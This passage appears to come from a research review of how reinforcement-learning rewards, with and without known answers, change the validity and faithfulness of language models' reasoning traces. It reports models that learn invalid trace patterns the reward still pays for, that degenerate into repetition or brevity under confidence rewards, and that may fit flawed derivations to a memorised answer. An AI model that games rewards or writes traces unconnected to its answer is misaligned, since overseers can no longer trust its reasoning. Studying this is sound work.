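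The link between validity and accuracy may be stronger in models with broader training. After fine-tuning on A\* traces written as English sentences, Qwen3-8B-Base found a correct path in more than 99% of the test mazes of each loop-free type, all with valid traces. On cave-like mazes, which were not in its fine-tuning data, it found a correct path in 53.4%, and 33.7% of those paths had a valid trace.

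### Maze traces under reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with GRPO, using a reward for correct solutions that ignored the trace. This corresponds to known-answer training and allows a before-and-after comparison with an exact checker. For the random-wall model on its own type of maze, the results were:

| | Before | After 70 steps | After 140 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
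| Correct paths | 56.2% | 82.4% | 89.1% |
| Conditional validity rate | 81.1% | 65.3% | 43.4% |
| Joint rate | 45.6% | 53.8% | 38.7% |

The joint rate, the share of mazes the model solved with valid traces, is calculated here by multiplying the first two rows. It rose and then fell below its starting value, so an auditor who compared only the first two checkpoints would have reported an increase and missed the later decline.

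By contrast, the loop-free model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its conditional validity rate rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. The effect seems to depend on the starting traces. In models that had learned from a mixture of matching and swapped traces, reinforcement learning raised the conditional validity rate from 84.9% to 91.9% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, but lowered it from 30.3% to 13.2% when three-quarters were.

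These results test Wen and colleagues' theorem. Across all five types of test maze, about 97% of the random-wall model's valid traces led to a correct path before reinforcement learning, compared with 10% of its invalid ones. The theorem therefore predicts that the share of valid traces should increase. It rose at first, from 39.7% to 41.8%, but then fell to 32.8%. By then, 53% of invalid traces led to a correct path, although Wen and colleagues had suggested that this rate would fall during training. A plausible explanation is that the model learned invalid ways of writing traces that reliably preceded correct paths, and the reward reinforced them as strongly as valid ones.

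Most of the added errors involved closing a cell that was not on the open list. This was the first error in 40% of traces, up from 18%, while formatting errors became less common. The evidence for the decline is also weak, because the researchers report only one reinforcement-learning run for this model. Repeating the imitation stage from a different random start appears to have changed the conditional rate by at least ten percentage points, although the table for that run may use a different denominator.

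### Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

The swapped-trace models show why an auditor might want to know how a trace affects the answer as well as whether its steps are valid. Yu and colleagues measured this before and after known-answer training. They chose 40 tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B had some success but room to improve, and trained on 20,000 examples of each. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and score the answers by rule, and included geometry, small sudokus, matrix rotation and sorting words. They also tested two other sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Llama model.

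Their first test, causal importance of reasoning, cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer after the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. The score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

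A Bernoulli distribution describes a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the model gives that answer. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and at most 1 in bits. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout the trace, the score is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first four-fifths of the trace and 90% after that, the score is about 0.42.

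The second test, sufficiency of reasoning, checks whether another model can recover an answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. GPT-4o-mini then follows the remaining text twice, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A second verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.97.

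Known-answer training raised accuracy but did not reliably improve either score. For Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between scores before and after | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between change in score and gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote the trace. Some traces had almost no content. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, the Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

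The exception was a group of tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, where both scores reliably increased. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point line is a pattern in one model's results, not a general threshold. In the 7-billion-parameter model, neither score correlated significantly with performance. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, both scores improved even though accuracy rose by only 45 points, from 11% to 56%.

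Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could solve many of the puzzles without a trace, so they trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. These results support the view that traces with low scores contribute little to accuracy.

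The scores also depended on how the model was trained. On eight low-scoring tasks, the researchers first had the model imitate traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then applied known-answer training. With 64 example traces, causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency near 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either score to the known-answer reward also raised both scores, with little change in accuracy.

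### Why these scores do not measure validity

Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness and validity as separate targets for evaluation, and simple examples show how far they can diverge. The scores in this table are expectations, not measurements:

| Trace | False step? | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of 9 is 4, so 5 butterflies are left | Yes | High if the model relies on the 4 | High |
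| A sound derivation of an answer the model already knew | No | Near 0 | High |
| A promise to fill in a sudoku by following the rules, with no digits worked out | No | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The trace with the false triangle comes from the MATH run in which both scores improved. The trace with the miscounted binary digits comes from a model whose reward included one of the scores. So a rise in either score is not evidence that steps have become more accurate.

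The tests are most useful for traces like the sudoku example, which a model in the study wrote. It contains no false statements, so an auditor using the first-false-step rule would count it as sound. If training replaced flawed derivations with empty promises of this kind, the conditional validity rate would rise, and a fall in sufficiency would show why. Causal importance helps show whether the written argument affected the answer, but it cannot show that the argument's content mattered. The swapped-trace maze models would probably score well on causal importance, since they seem to depend on having a trace to find the path, even though their traces describe the wrong maze.

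Neither test needs a reference answer, so researchers could apply both before and after label-free training. Causal importance would need careful interpretation when training uses confidence rewards, because it depends on the same kind of probabilities that these rewards change. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 10% without a trace and 50% after the full trace. The divergence between these probabilities is about 0.15 bits. If training raises the second probability to 99% and leaves the first unchanged, the divergence rises to about 0.72 bits, even if the trace is the same. An auditor should therefore report the probabilities with and without the trace alongside the score.

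## Audits of models trained on known answers

The control run in a label-free audit trains the model on known answers. Several groups have already compared reasoning traces from before and after such training to see how it affects the steps. All the training in this section used reference answers, and some of it also used reference steps, so these audits do not show what a majority-vote or confidence reward would do.

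### A 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems

Wen and colleagues set out to answer a criticism of known-answer training. Yue and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, catches up with its trained version if both get enough attempts at each question. The usual measure of this is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ traces has the right answer. If $C$ of $G$ sampled traces have the right answer and $D$ of them also have valid reasoning, the estimates for one question are

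$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that $K$ traces drawn from the $G$ traces include no success. Suppose a model writes 10 traces, 4 traces have the right answer, and 1 of those 4 is valid. Pass@5 is then 97.6%, but CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On answers alone, the base model caught up as $K$ grew and sometimes overtook the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data cutoff.

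Results were weaker on the other three benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts, either because they were easy or because it had seen them before. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to DAPO's training questions, which were all mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

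One of their examples shows how flawed reasoning can raise a base model's Pass@K. The problem colours each corner of a regular octagon red or blue at random. It asks for the chance that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. Qwen2.5-32B counted the suitable colourings by the number of blue corners:

| Blue corners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
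| Count in the trace | 1 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 46 | 115 |
| Correct count | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 22 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the errors cancel and the probability, 115/256, is right. This is unlikely to happen by chance, so the model may have memorized the answer and adjusted the counts to fit, although the trace is not proof of this.

### How the judge could have affected the result

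The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Its prompt contained the problem and the solution but no reference answer, so it could not just compare answers. It judged each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues reported the results under three rules, which accept a trace if at least one, at least two or all three verdicts are positive.

They argue that requiring three positive verdicts makes wrongly accepted traces rare. If the judge passes 10% of flawed traces and its mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of flawed traces would pass all three times. But the same model reads the same text with the same prompt each time, so a trace that misleads it once may well mislead it again. They also report that at least one of the rules was right in every difficult case they examined. This is weak reassurance, because when the verdicts differ, the "any" rule accepts the trace and the "all" rule rejects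 it, so one of them has to be right.

The two kinds of judge error have different effects at large $K$. Suppose a base model generates 1,024 traces for a hard question, 30 of which have the right answer and none of which is valid. If the judge, using a single verdict per trace, has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each flawed trace, there is a 96% chance that it passes at least one of the 30, which makes CoT-Pass@1024 for this question 100%. Wrong passes tend to hide a real difference between two models when $K$ is large, so they are unlikely to explain the lasting gap on AIME.

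Wrongly rejecting sound traces is a more serious concern. The judge must decide whether the reasoning is "valid and complete," and its prompt lists omissions as a type of error. The base model often writes tersely. In one AIME solution, it sets up a volume calculation for a tetrahedron, mentions "calculating the values" without showing any calculation, and gives the correct answer, 104. That trace would fail under any rule because it also uses a false volume formula. But a sound trace that skips routine algebra might also fail, and if the base model usually writes that way, more attempts would not help it much. Since the judge labels each error by type, a recount that ignored omissions would show how much of the gap comes from writing out more steps.

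The manual checks do not settle this because Wen and colleagues concentrated on difficult problems where the base model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. These checks can confirm that the judge was right to reject those traces, but they provide little evidence of how many sound base-model traces it rejected or how many flaws it missed in the trained model's work.

### Validity during training

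Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and checked traces as it progressed. They first sampled 64 traces from the base model for each of about 17,000 training questions. They called a question easy if at least one trace had the right answer and hard if none did.

The average conditional validity rate rose steadily for both easy and hard questions, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within the first 20 training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the conditional validity rate.

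The starting rate for hard questions is uncertain because the base model gave no right answers to them in 64 attempts, which left little to measure. The rise on easy questions is more informative. Wen and colleagues' theorem does not explain it, and part of it could come from the judge becoming more lenient as the writing changes.

An audit of label-free training could reuse their sorting procedure. The 64 base-model traces also give each question's majority answer, so an auditor could use them to separate questions whose majority answer is correct from those whose majority answer is wrong.

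*FAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable trend during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose steadily, but the proportion of flawed correct traces stayed at about 30%. *FAPO* interprets this as a failure to move from unreliable reasoning to genuine problem-solving, which implies that the conditional validity rate stayed near 70%. The simple model of optimal updates also predicts a flat rate. (If the 30% is instead a share of all traces, the conditional rate improved as accuracy rose.) According to *FAPO*, flawed correct traces help somewhat early on, because they let the model reach right answers before it can produce fully sound solutions, but rewarding them as much as sound solutions later holds training back.

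The two trends may differ because of the judges, the questions or the method of averaging.

*ContextRL* (2026) counted responses that reached the reference answer through flawed reasoning while training a model that handles images and text. In one pass through the training data, the model produced about 230,000 responses, and a reward model with access to extra context rejected 118,000 of them. Of those, 20,600 matched the reference answer but contained reasoning mistakes. That is 8.9% of all responses, or about 15% of those with a matching answer if every accepted response also matched. The count covers a single pass, during which the reward already penalised these responses, so it cannot show whether ordinary known-answer training makes them more or less common.

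### A score that starts at zero

Samineni and colleagues studied a far smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o translated each response into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and looked for errors. The researchers sorted the test problems by whether the base model and the trained model had solved them.

They report that coherence rose from 0% to about 85% on problems that only the trained model solved. They check coherence only in traces with right answers and count a problem as incoherent if it has none, so the base model scores 0% on these problems by definition, whatever the quality of its steps. Its wrong answers imply an error somewhere, but the accuracy figures already show that. The 85% does add information, since it means that GPT-4o found an error in every correct-answer trace for about 15%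 of the newly solved problems.

Coherence also improved on problems that both models solved, which is the fairer comparison, reaching up to 96% after training. This result is most convincing with one attempt per problem. With several attempts, a problem counts as coherent if at least one correct-answer trace has no detected error, which favours the model with more correct answers. Suppose each correct-answer trace has a 70% chance of having no detected error, both before and after training. A base model with 2 correct traces out of 16 would score 91% on average, and a trained model with 12 would score almost 100%, although neither writes sounder traces.

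The human-annotated test set contained 25 responses for each of the four error types and 100 with no error. If GPT-4o's accuracy of 57.8% covers all 200 equally, it is only 7.8 points higher than the 50% a program would score by always answering "no error". Choosing the exact error type is harder than noticing that an error exists, so GPT-4o may be better at noticing errors, which is what matters for coherence, but the single accuracy figure doesn't measure that separately.

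The prompt could also favour one style of writing. GPT-4o is instructed not to flag an error when in doubt, yet in one of the prompt's examples a trace is marked as faulty for leaving out a division. The trace has the correct total that Alice paid, \$54,000 for 3,600 acorns, and the correct price of \$15 each, but it does not show 54,000 ÷ 3,600. A model that learned to show such divisions would score higher on coherence without making fewer false statements.

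### Rewarding the steps themselves

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the same small model on the same dataset with a similar setup but different rewards. One version rewarded only a correct final answer. Another, called process-only, rewarded the share of the model's steps that matched an expected intermediate calculation from GSM8K's reference solutions, with a penalty for overlong traces. Others combined the two rewards. To study the reasoning, the researchers chose 45 test questions, 15 at each of three difficulty levels.

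| Reward | Accuracy, all test questions | Valid traces, 45 questions | Steps matching the reference, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33% | 56% | 79% |
| Final answer only | 54% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 64% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61% | 60% | 84% |

Accuracy rose under every reward, but validity fell under two of the three shown here. According to the abstract, process-only training produced traces with higher step validity than answer-only training, but these figures contradict that. Process-only traces were also much longer than the reference solutions and, according to GPT-4o, often contained contradictions. This may be because the reward gives credit for each matching number, whether or not it follows from the steps before it. Access to reference steps therefore does not ensure that a reward favors valid reasoning.

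The fall from 56% to 40% under the final-answer reward is a change from 25 valid traces to 18, which could easily be chance. The fall to 22%, or 10 traces, is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but it comes from a single training run, and a second run with a different random start might give another result.

The drop under the final-answer reward may not contradict Samineni and colleagues' finding that coherence improved, because Palandye and colleagues scored traces whether or not the answer was right. They counted a trace as valid if it contained no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps, a standard that a trace with a wrong answer can meet. The base model's validity of 56% is well above its accuracy of 33%, even though the 45 questions are harder than the test set as a whole.

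One question involves buying crepe paper to go around a rectangle of 20 by 15 feet. The base model and the answer-only model both calculated the area, 300 square feet, instead of the perimeter, 70 feet. Such a trace could pass as internally consistent even though it solves the wrong problem. The paper does not explain who or what assigned the validity labels. It also uses the name CoT-Pass@1 for plain answer accuracy, so those figures are not comparable with Wen and colleagues' measure.

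### The same task at three model sizes

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes on one task. Each question describes ten yes-or-no variables, which of them influence which others, and the relevant probabilities. The model must work out the probability of one variable after observing or changing another. A program calculates the exact answer, and the reward depends mainly on whether the model's answer matches it to two decimal places.

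The judge, o4-mini, looked for derivation errors in the same 80 questions of each type before and after training. These include misusing a rule of probability or treating two related variables as independent. For one of the three question types, the results were:

| Model | Derivation error, before | Derivation error, after | No derivation, before | No derivation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 80% | 41% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
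| 7 billion | 40% | 16% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved most clearly, from 32 flawed traces to 13. The largest model had little room to improve. The smallest appears to have halved its error rate, but partly because it skipped the derivation more often. The correct method usually requires marginalization, which means summing probabilities over all possible values of the other relevant variables. The share of the smallest model's traces that didn't attempt marginalization rose from 36% to 80%.

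In one example, the trained 3-billion-parameter model restates the question, misinterprets it and then gives two numbers with no calculation. Accuracy on questions about the effect of an intervention still rose from 16% to 50%, although a model of the same size trained to answer directly, without reasoning, reached 56%. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy also rose on some puzzles even though the trace no longer contained enough information to recover the answer.

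Lu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model stopped calculating because its calculations had rarely led to the right answer. This fits Wen and colleagues' theorem, which applies only if valid reasoning succeeds more often than the alternatives. Training also did not teach the models a method they lacked for counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if one variable had been different. These questions call for a second copy of the causal diagram, but Lu and colleagues saw no model attempt this before or after training. Describing the method in the prompt barely changed accuracy.

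Derivation errors are only part of the picture. Separate prompts asked o4-mini to look for wrongly copied probabilities and arithmetic mistakes, and Lu and colleagues report that calculation errors also fell in models that were competent enough at the start. They use one trace from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to illustrate the parts of the task:

$$0.83 \times 0.49 + 0.22 \times 0.51 = 0.4067 + 0.1112 = 0.5179$$

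The second product should be 0.1122, which makes the total 0.5189. Both totals round to 0.52, so the answer is right and this is a flawed correct trace. The derivation check would pass it by design.

The first author agreed with the judge, o4-mini, on 25 of 30 verdicts about derivation errors. The largest model's reported error rate was only 5%, so the judge must have flagged few of its sound traces. However, the figures combine traces with right and wrong answers, so part of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement accompanies its higher accuracy. They do not show whether the reasoning behind its correct answers became sounder.

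### Are the valid steps new?

A rise in validity could mean that the model learned better steps or used familiar ones more reliably. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) investigates this with physics problems. For each problem, a reader compared a correct derivation from the trained model with an incorrect one from the base model, without knowing which model wrote each, and identified the step that made the difference. The researchers then searched for that step in the base model's other attempts.

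The readers identified 26 decisive steps in the trained model's derivations for a sample of problems that the base model solved in five to seven of eight attempts. The base model had used each of these steps correctly in at least one successful attempt. The readers identified another 25 decisive steps for problems that the base model never solved and on which it left at least one attempt unfinished. The base model had stated 17 of these without carrying them through and had used the other 8 correctly before failing elsewhere. In these samples, training seems to have made the model better at completing arguments whose key steps it could already produce. This is compatible with a higher share of valid traces, because an argument can become valid once the model stops making mistakes around such a step.

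In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in reasoning about GSM8K problems. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect the mistakes from the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, at 13 checkpoints. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 across all checkpoints and three types of error, with no sign of improvement.

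Bangera and Gupta conclude from this that training leads the model to put its best thinking first and "does not change what that thinking is". The evidence is narrower than that, because the probes measure whether the model's internal activity differs when someone else's mistake is present. A model could avoid more mistakes in its own traces without improving on this test. The model's accuracy on the first attempt also rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the probes had little change in performance to reflect.

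### Why the audits disagree

The table compares the audits that give results from before and after training, along with the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues.

| Audit | Model | Task | Checker | Traces checked | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | Competition mathematics | 8-billion-parameter judge, three verdicts | Right answers | Conditional validity rate rose |
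| Samineni and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Grade-school mathematics | GPT-4o | Right answers | Coherence rose |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Grade-school mathematics | Not stated | All | Validity fell from 56% to 40% with answer-only reward |
| Lu and colleagues | 3, 7 and 32 billion | Causal probability | o4-mini | All | Errors fell at 7 billion, no change at 32 billion, fewer derivations at 3 billion |
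| Valmeekam and colleagues | Small, trained from scratch | Mazes | Exact program | Right answers | Conditional validity rate rose slightly in one model and fell sharply in another |

The starting model's ability on the task explains the pattern better than model size alone. The two audits of the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave conflicting results, and the 32-billion-parameter models improved on AIME but not on the causal questions. Training has little to improve if the model already derives answers correctly almost every time, while guessing may earn as much reward as reasoning if its derivations usually fail. The clearest gains appear between these extremes, where valid derivations succeed often enough for the reward to favour them. This does not always hold, since one maze model's traces became less valid even though its valid traces had initially succeeded far more often than its invalid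 ones.

The judges are another source of disagreement. Wen and colleagues, Samineni and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all compared some machine verdicts with human ones, but none reports the judge's accuracy separately for traces from before and after training. Part of the improvement in each study could therefore come from a judge's bias toward the trained model's style. The maze experiments avoid this problem because a program replayed every trace.

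## What has been measured in models trained without labels

No comparable audit seems to exist for label-free training. A limited search of preprints found no study in which people, a judge model or a program labelled reasoning steps before and after training with a majority-vote or confidence reward, but the search was too narrow to rule one out.

Most studies of label-free rewards report only whether final answers are right. Some also track text features such as length, repetition, or how often words like "wait" appear. These features can show that a model writes differently after training, but they can't show which reasoning steps are false.

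### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with five label-free rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, the negative entropy that RENT uses, the average log-probability of the output's tokens, and the probability of the whole output. They tuned the settings separately for each reward. Accuracy on competition problems typically rose and then fell.

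In the majority-vote run, agreement among the samples kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings affected when training collapsed but rarely prevented it. With 32 samples per question, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data. The most stable combination of settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. He et al. call this pattern universal, although self-certainty showed neither a collapse nor much improvement when they varied the number of samples.

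Majority-vote training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did not. Training on 32 problems also moved the model's outputs about half as far from the starting model's as training on 512 did. He et al. suggest that the model overfits to a few specific problems without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

Agreement among a model's samples can remain a sign of correctness during label-free training. *RESTRAIN* (2025) examined Qwen3-4B-Base after 510 steps of a method that gives some weight to minority answers as well as the most common one. The most common answer to a training question was right less often when fewer samples agreed on it.

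The starting model matters too. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with each kind of reward. Their accuracies on MATH-500 were:

| Model size | Before training | TTRL (votes) | INTUITOR (confidence) | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.4% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% | 57.4% |
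| 3 billion | 54.2% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |

The smallest model's early samples often contained no right answer, so the vote could only reward wrong ones. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that TTRL helps mainly on tasks that already suit the model. One model gained 21.3 percentage points on MATH-500 but only 0.3 on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

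These studies measured answers, and some of the results are hard to interpret as changes in reasoning. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% on MATH-500 but 55% on the easier GSM8K. Much of its 50-point gain on MATH-500 may therefore come from something simpler than better reasoning, such as writing answers in a form the scoring program can read. INTUITOR raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 5 points but cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 27%. Without reading the traces, nobody can tell whether the model lost the ability to solve grade-school problems or only stopped presenting its answers properly.

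Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that audited causal reasoning, report a sharper collapse in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with INTUITOR on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. In another of their comparisons, INTUITOR still ended with 62.7% accuracy. He and colleagues, working with a similar model, had found that self-certainty was one of the slowest rewards to degrade. The two teams used different training problems and settings, and neither isolated the reason their results differ.

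The results of an audit that compared only the first and last checkpoints would depend heavily on when training stopped. If accuracy is zero at a checkpoint, the conditional validity rate is undefined because there are no correct answers to condition on. An auditor would also want a checkpoint near peak accuracy, but finding it requires known answers.

He et al. propose a related measure, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from the vote match those from the answer key. Across seven models, those in which this step came later tended to gain more from training with known answers. The definition of a matching reward uses the answer key, although He et al. say the measure needs no known answers.

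### Collapse into brevity or repetition

The five rewards failed in different ways, and the formulas explain two of the failures. Under one reward, the probability of the whole output, the model's answers became too short. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so longer outputs tend to receive lower rewards. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 20-token output has a probability of about 12%, while a 200-token output has a probability below one in a billion.

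Using negative entropy or average log-probability as the reward led to repetition instead. Both are averages over the output's tokens, so adding highly predictable text raises them. Suppose an output of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.02, the overall average drops to 0.14. The negative-entropy reward rises from −0.5 to −0.14, although the added text contributes nothing to the solution.

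Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more gradually. He and colleagues suggest that voting avoids these problems because it depends on answers rather than individual tokens. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, but they think it is less aggressive because it compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution at each position.

Length and entropy are indirect measures of how training changes the reasoning steps. They show that a model trained on output probability eventually writes less, but not whether the steps it leaves out are true or false. Repetition doesn't show whether steps are true either, since a model can repeat a true statement as easily as a false one.

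Lu and colleagues measured repetition more directly, as the share of each response made up of its most frequent word. Between INTUITOR's best and final checkpoints, the average share rose from 9.1% to 11.5%. With their own method, described below, it rose from 9.4% to 10.1%. This supports the claim that INTUITOR makes responses more repetitive, but the share would also be higher in a response where the model checks its work several times.

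One of Lu and colleagues' examples comes closer to an inspection of steps. In a response from INTUITOR's final checkpoint, the model repeatedly lists and checks the divisors of 284 but leaves out 142, although it had earlier calculated 284/2 = 142. Its average self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 at the best checkpoint. Under the first-false-step rule, an annotator could mark the point where the model first presents the incomplete list as complete. The example shows that repeated checking and high confidence can accompany an obvious error. But it was chosen as an illustration, so it cannot show whether such errors became more common with training.

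### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens, and each run lasted 100 rounds with eight samples per round. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one produced by always picking the most probable token.

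The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or already wrong, as expected from the sharpening theorem.

The outcome depended on whether the most confident of the eight samples was right. On the two problems that improved, it usually was, even though the greedy answer was wrong at the start. On the problem that got worse, the most confident sample alternated between right and wrong.

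This experiment measured only answers. An answer could stay right for 100 rounds while its derivation became cleaner, picked up errors or disappeared. Checking one greedy trace per problem from before and after training would mean reading only 50 traces in all. This would not give a precise rate, but it would show whether the model keeps its derivation as its confidence grows.

He and colleagues then tested whether the effect carries over to other problems. They trained the model separately on six problems for which its most confident sample was mostly wrong. Its greedy answers to two problems outside the training set both changed from wrong to right.

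The two test problems were the two that had improved in the first experiment. The model's most confident samples on them already tended to be right, so training that made it more confident in general could have corrected its greedy answers without teaching it anything about solving the problems. He and colleagues accept a version of this explanation, saying that sharpening still works if confidence matches correctness on the new problem. They did not test any problem on which the model was confidently wrong, where the same effect should make its answers worse.

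### Gains after training on wrong votes

In a larger experiment, reported under the heading "Incorrect Majority Votes Still Improve Reasoning", He et al. sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and identified problems where a wrong answer won with more than 40% of the vote. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 of these problems with a majority-vote reward. Each vote during training used eight new samples, so the right answer could still win. It won on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100.

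Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose anyway. He and colleagues show the gains in a graph but give no figures in the text. The word "reasoning" in their heading refers to these accuracies, since they did not check the steps behind the new right answers. Accuracy could have risen because the model learned to write better derivations, became more confident in answers it already favoured, or got better at finishing in the required format. The errors from wrong votes may also have partly cancelled out, as Wilson and colleagues argue they can.

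By the end of training, the model's samples on the 32 training problems had largely converged on wrong answers. A wrong answer is itself a false step, so hardly any of these traces could have been fully valid. If some of the early minority answers came from sound derivations, training removed them. The share of valid traces may therefore have fallen on the training problems even if it rose on the benchmarks, and an audit that pooled the two could miss both changes.

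In an appendix, He and colleagues ask whether label-free rewards really improve a model's capabilities or only make its answers more consistent. If TTRL only taught a model to repeat its own majority answers, they reason, a single sample from the trained model should not be more accurate than a vote over many samples from the starting model. They report the following results:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
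|---|---|---|
| Starting model, vote over 1,024 samples | 37.3% | 50.8% |
| After TTRL, average of single samples | 48.9% | 68.1% |

They conclude that TTRL does much more than enforce consistency, and that the trained models can solve a broader range of problems. The first conclusion has some support. If each question kept its original majority answer, as the sharpening theorem assumes, the trained model's accuracy could not exceed the starting model's voting accuracy by this much, so some questions must have gained a new, correct majority answer.

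The second conclusion would require evidence about which problems the starting model could not solve even with many attempts. Neither conclusion is about the reasoning steps. The models also trained on the problems used in the comparison, though without the answers.

He and colleagues say the test problems came from AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported 40.2%, not 68.1%, for the 7-billion-parameter model after TTRL on that benchmark. The table may describe a different benchmark or set-up.

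### When different mistakes lead to the same answer

Majority voting works better when wrong traces end in many different answers. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* by giving a model the same AMC mathematics problems in two formats, free-answer and four-option multiple choice. TTRL steadily improved accuracy in the free-answer format, but in the multiple-choice format accuracy rose and then collapsed.

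Their explanation builds on what Zuo and colleagues call a lucky hit. Even if the vote picks a wrong answer, a trace with a different wrong answer receives no reward, which is what it would have received from the answer key. Suppose that 4 of 32 samples are right and a wrong answer wins the vote:

| | Right answer | Winning wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Traces with the same reward as from the key |
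|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers | 4 | 8 | 20 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| Four options | 4 | 20 | 8 | 8 of 32 (25%) |

Wrong traces reach many different answers when the model can answer freely, so the vote correctly gives most of them no reward. With only four options, wrong traces often reach the same answer, and the vote rewards most of them. Fan and colleagues measured how well each format protects against these false rewards by subtracting the accuracy of the labels from the accuracy of the rewards. The difference was 0.246 with free answers and 0.001 with four options.

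The experiment is good evidence that the number of possible answers matters, since the model, questions and training procedure stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about reasoning. Fan and colleagues say that different mistaken rationales lead to the same wrong option, but they measured only the answers. The same collapse could occur if most of the wrong traces shared one mistake, and telling these explanations apart would require reading the traces.

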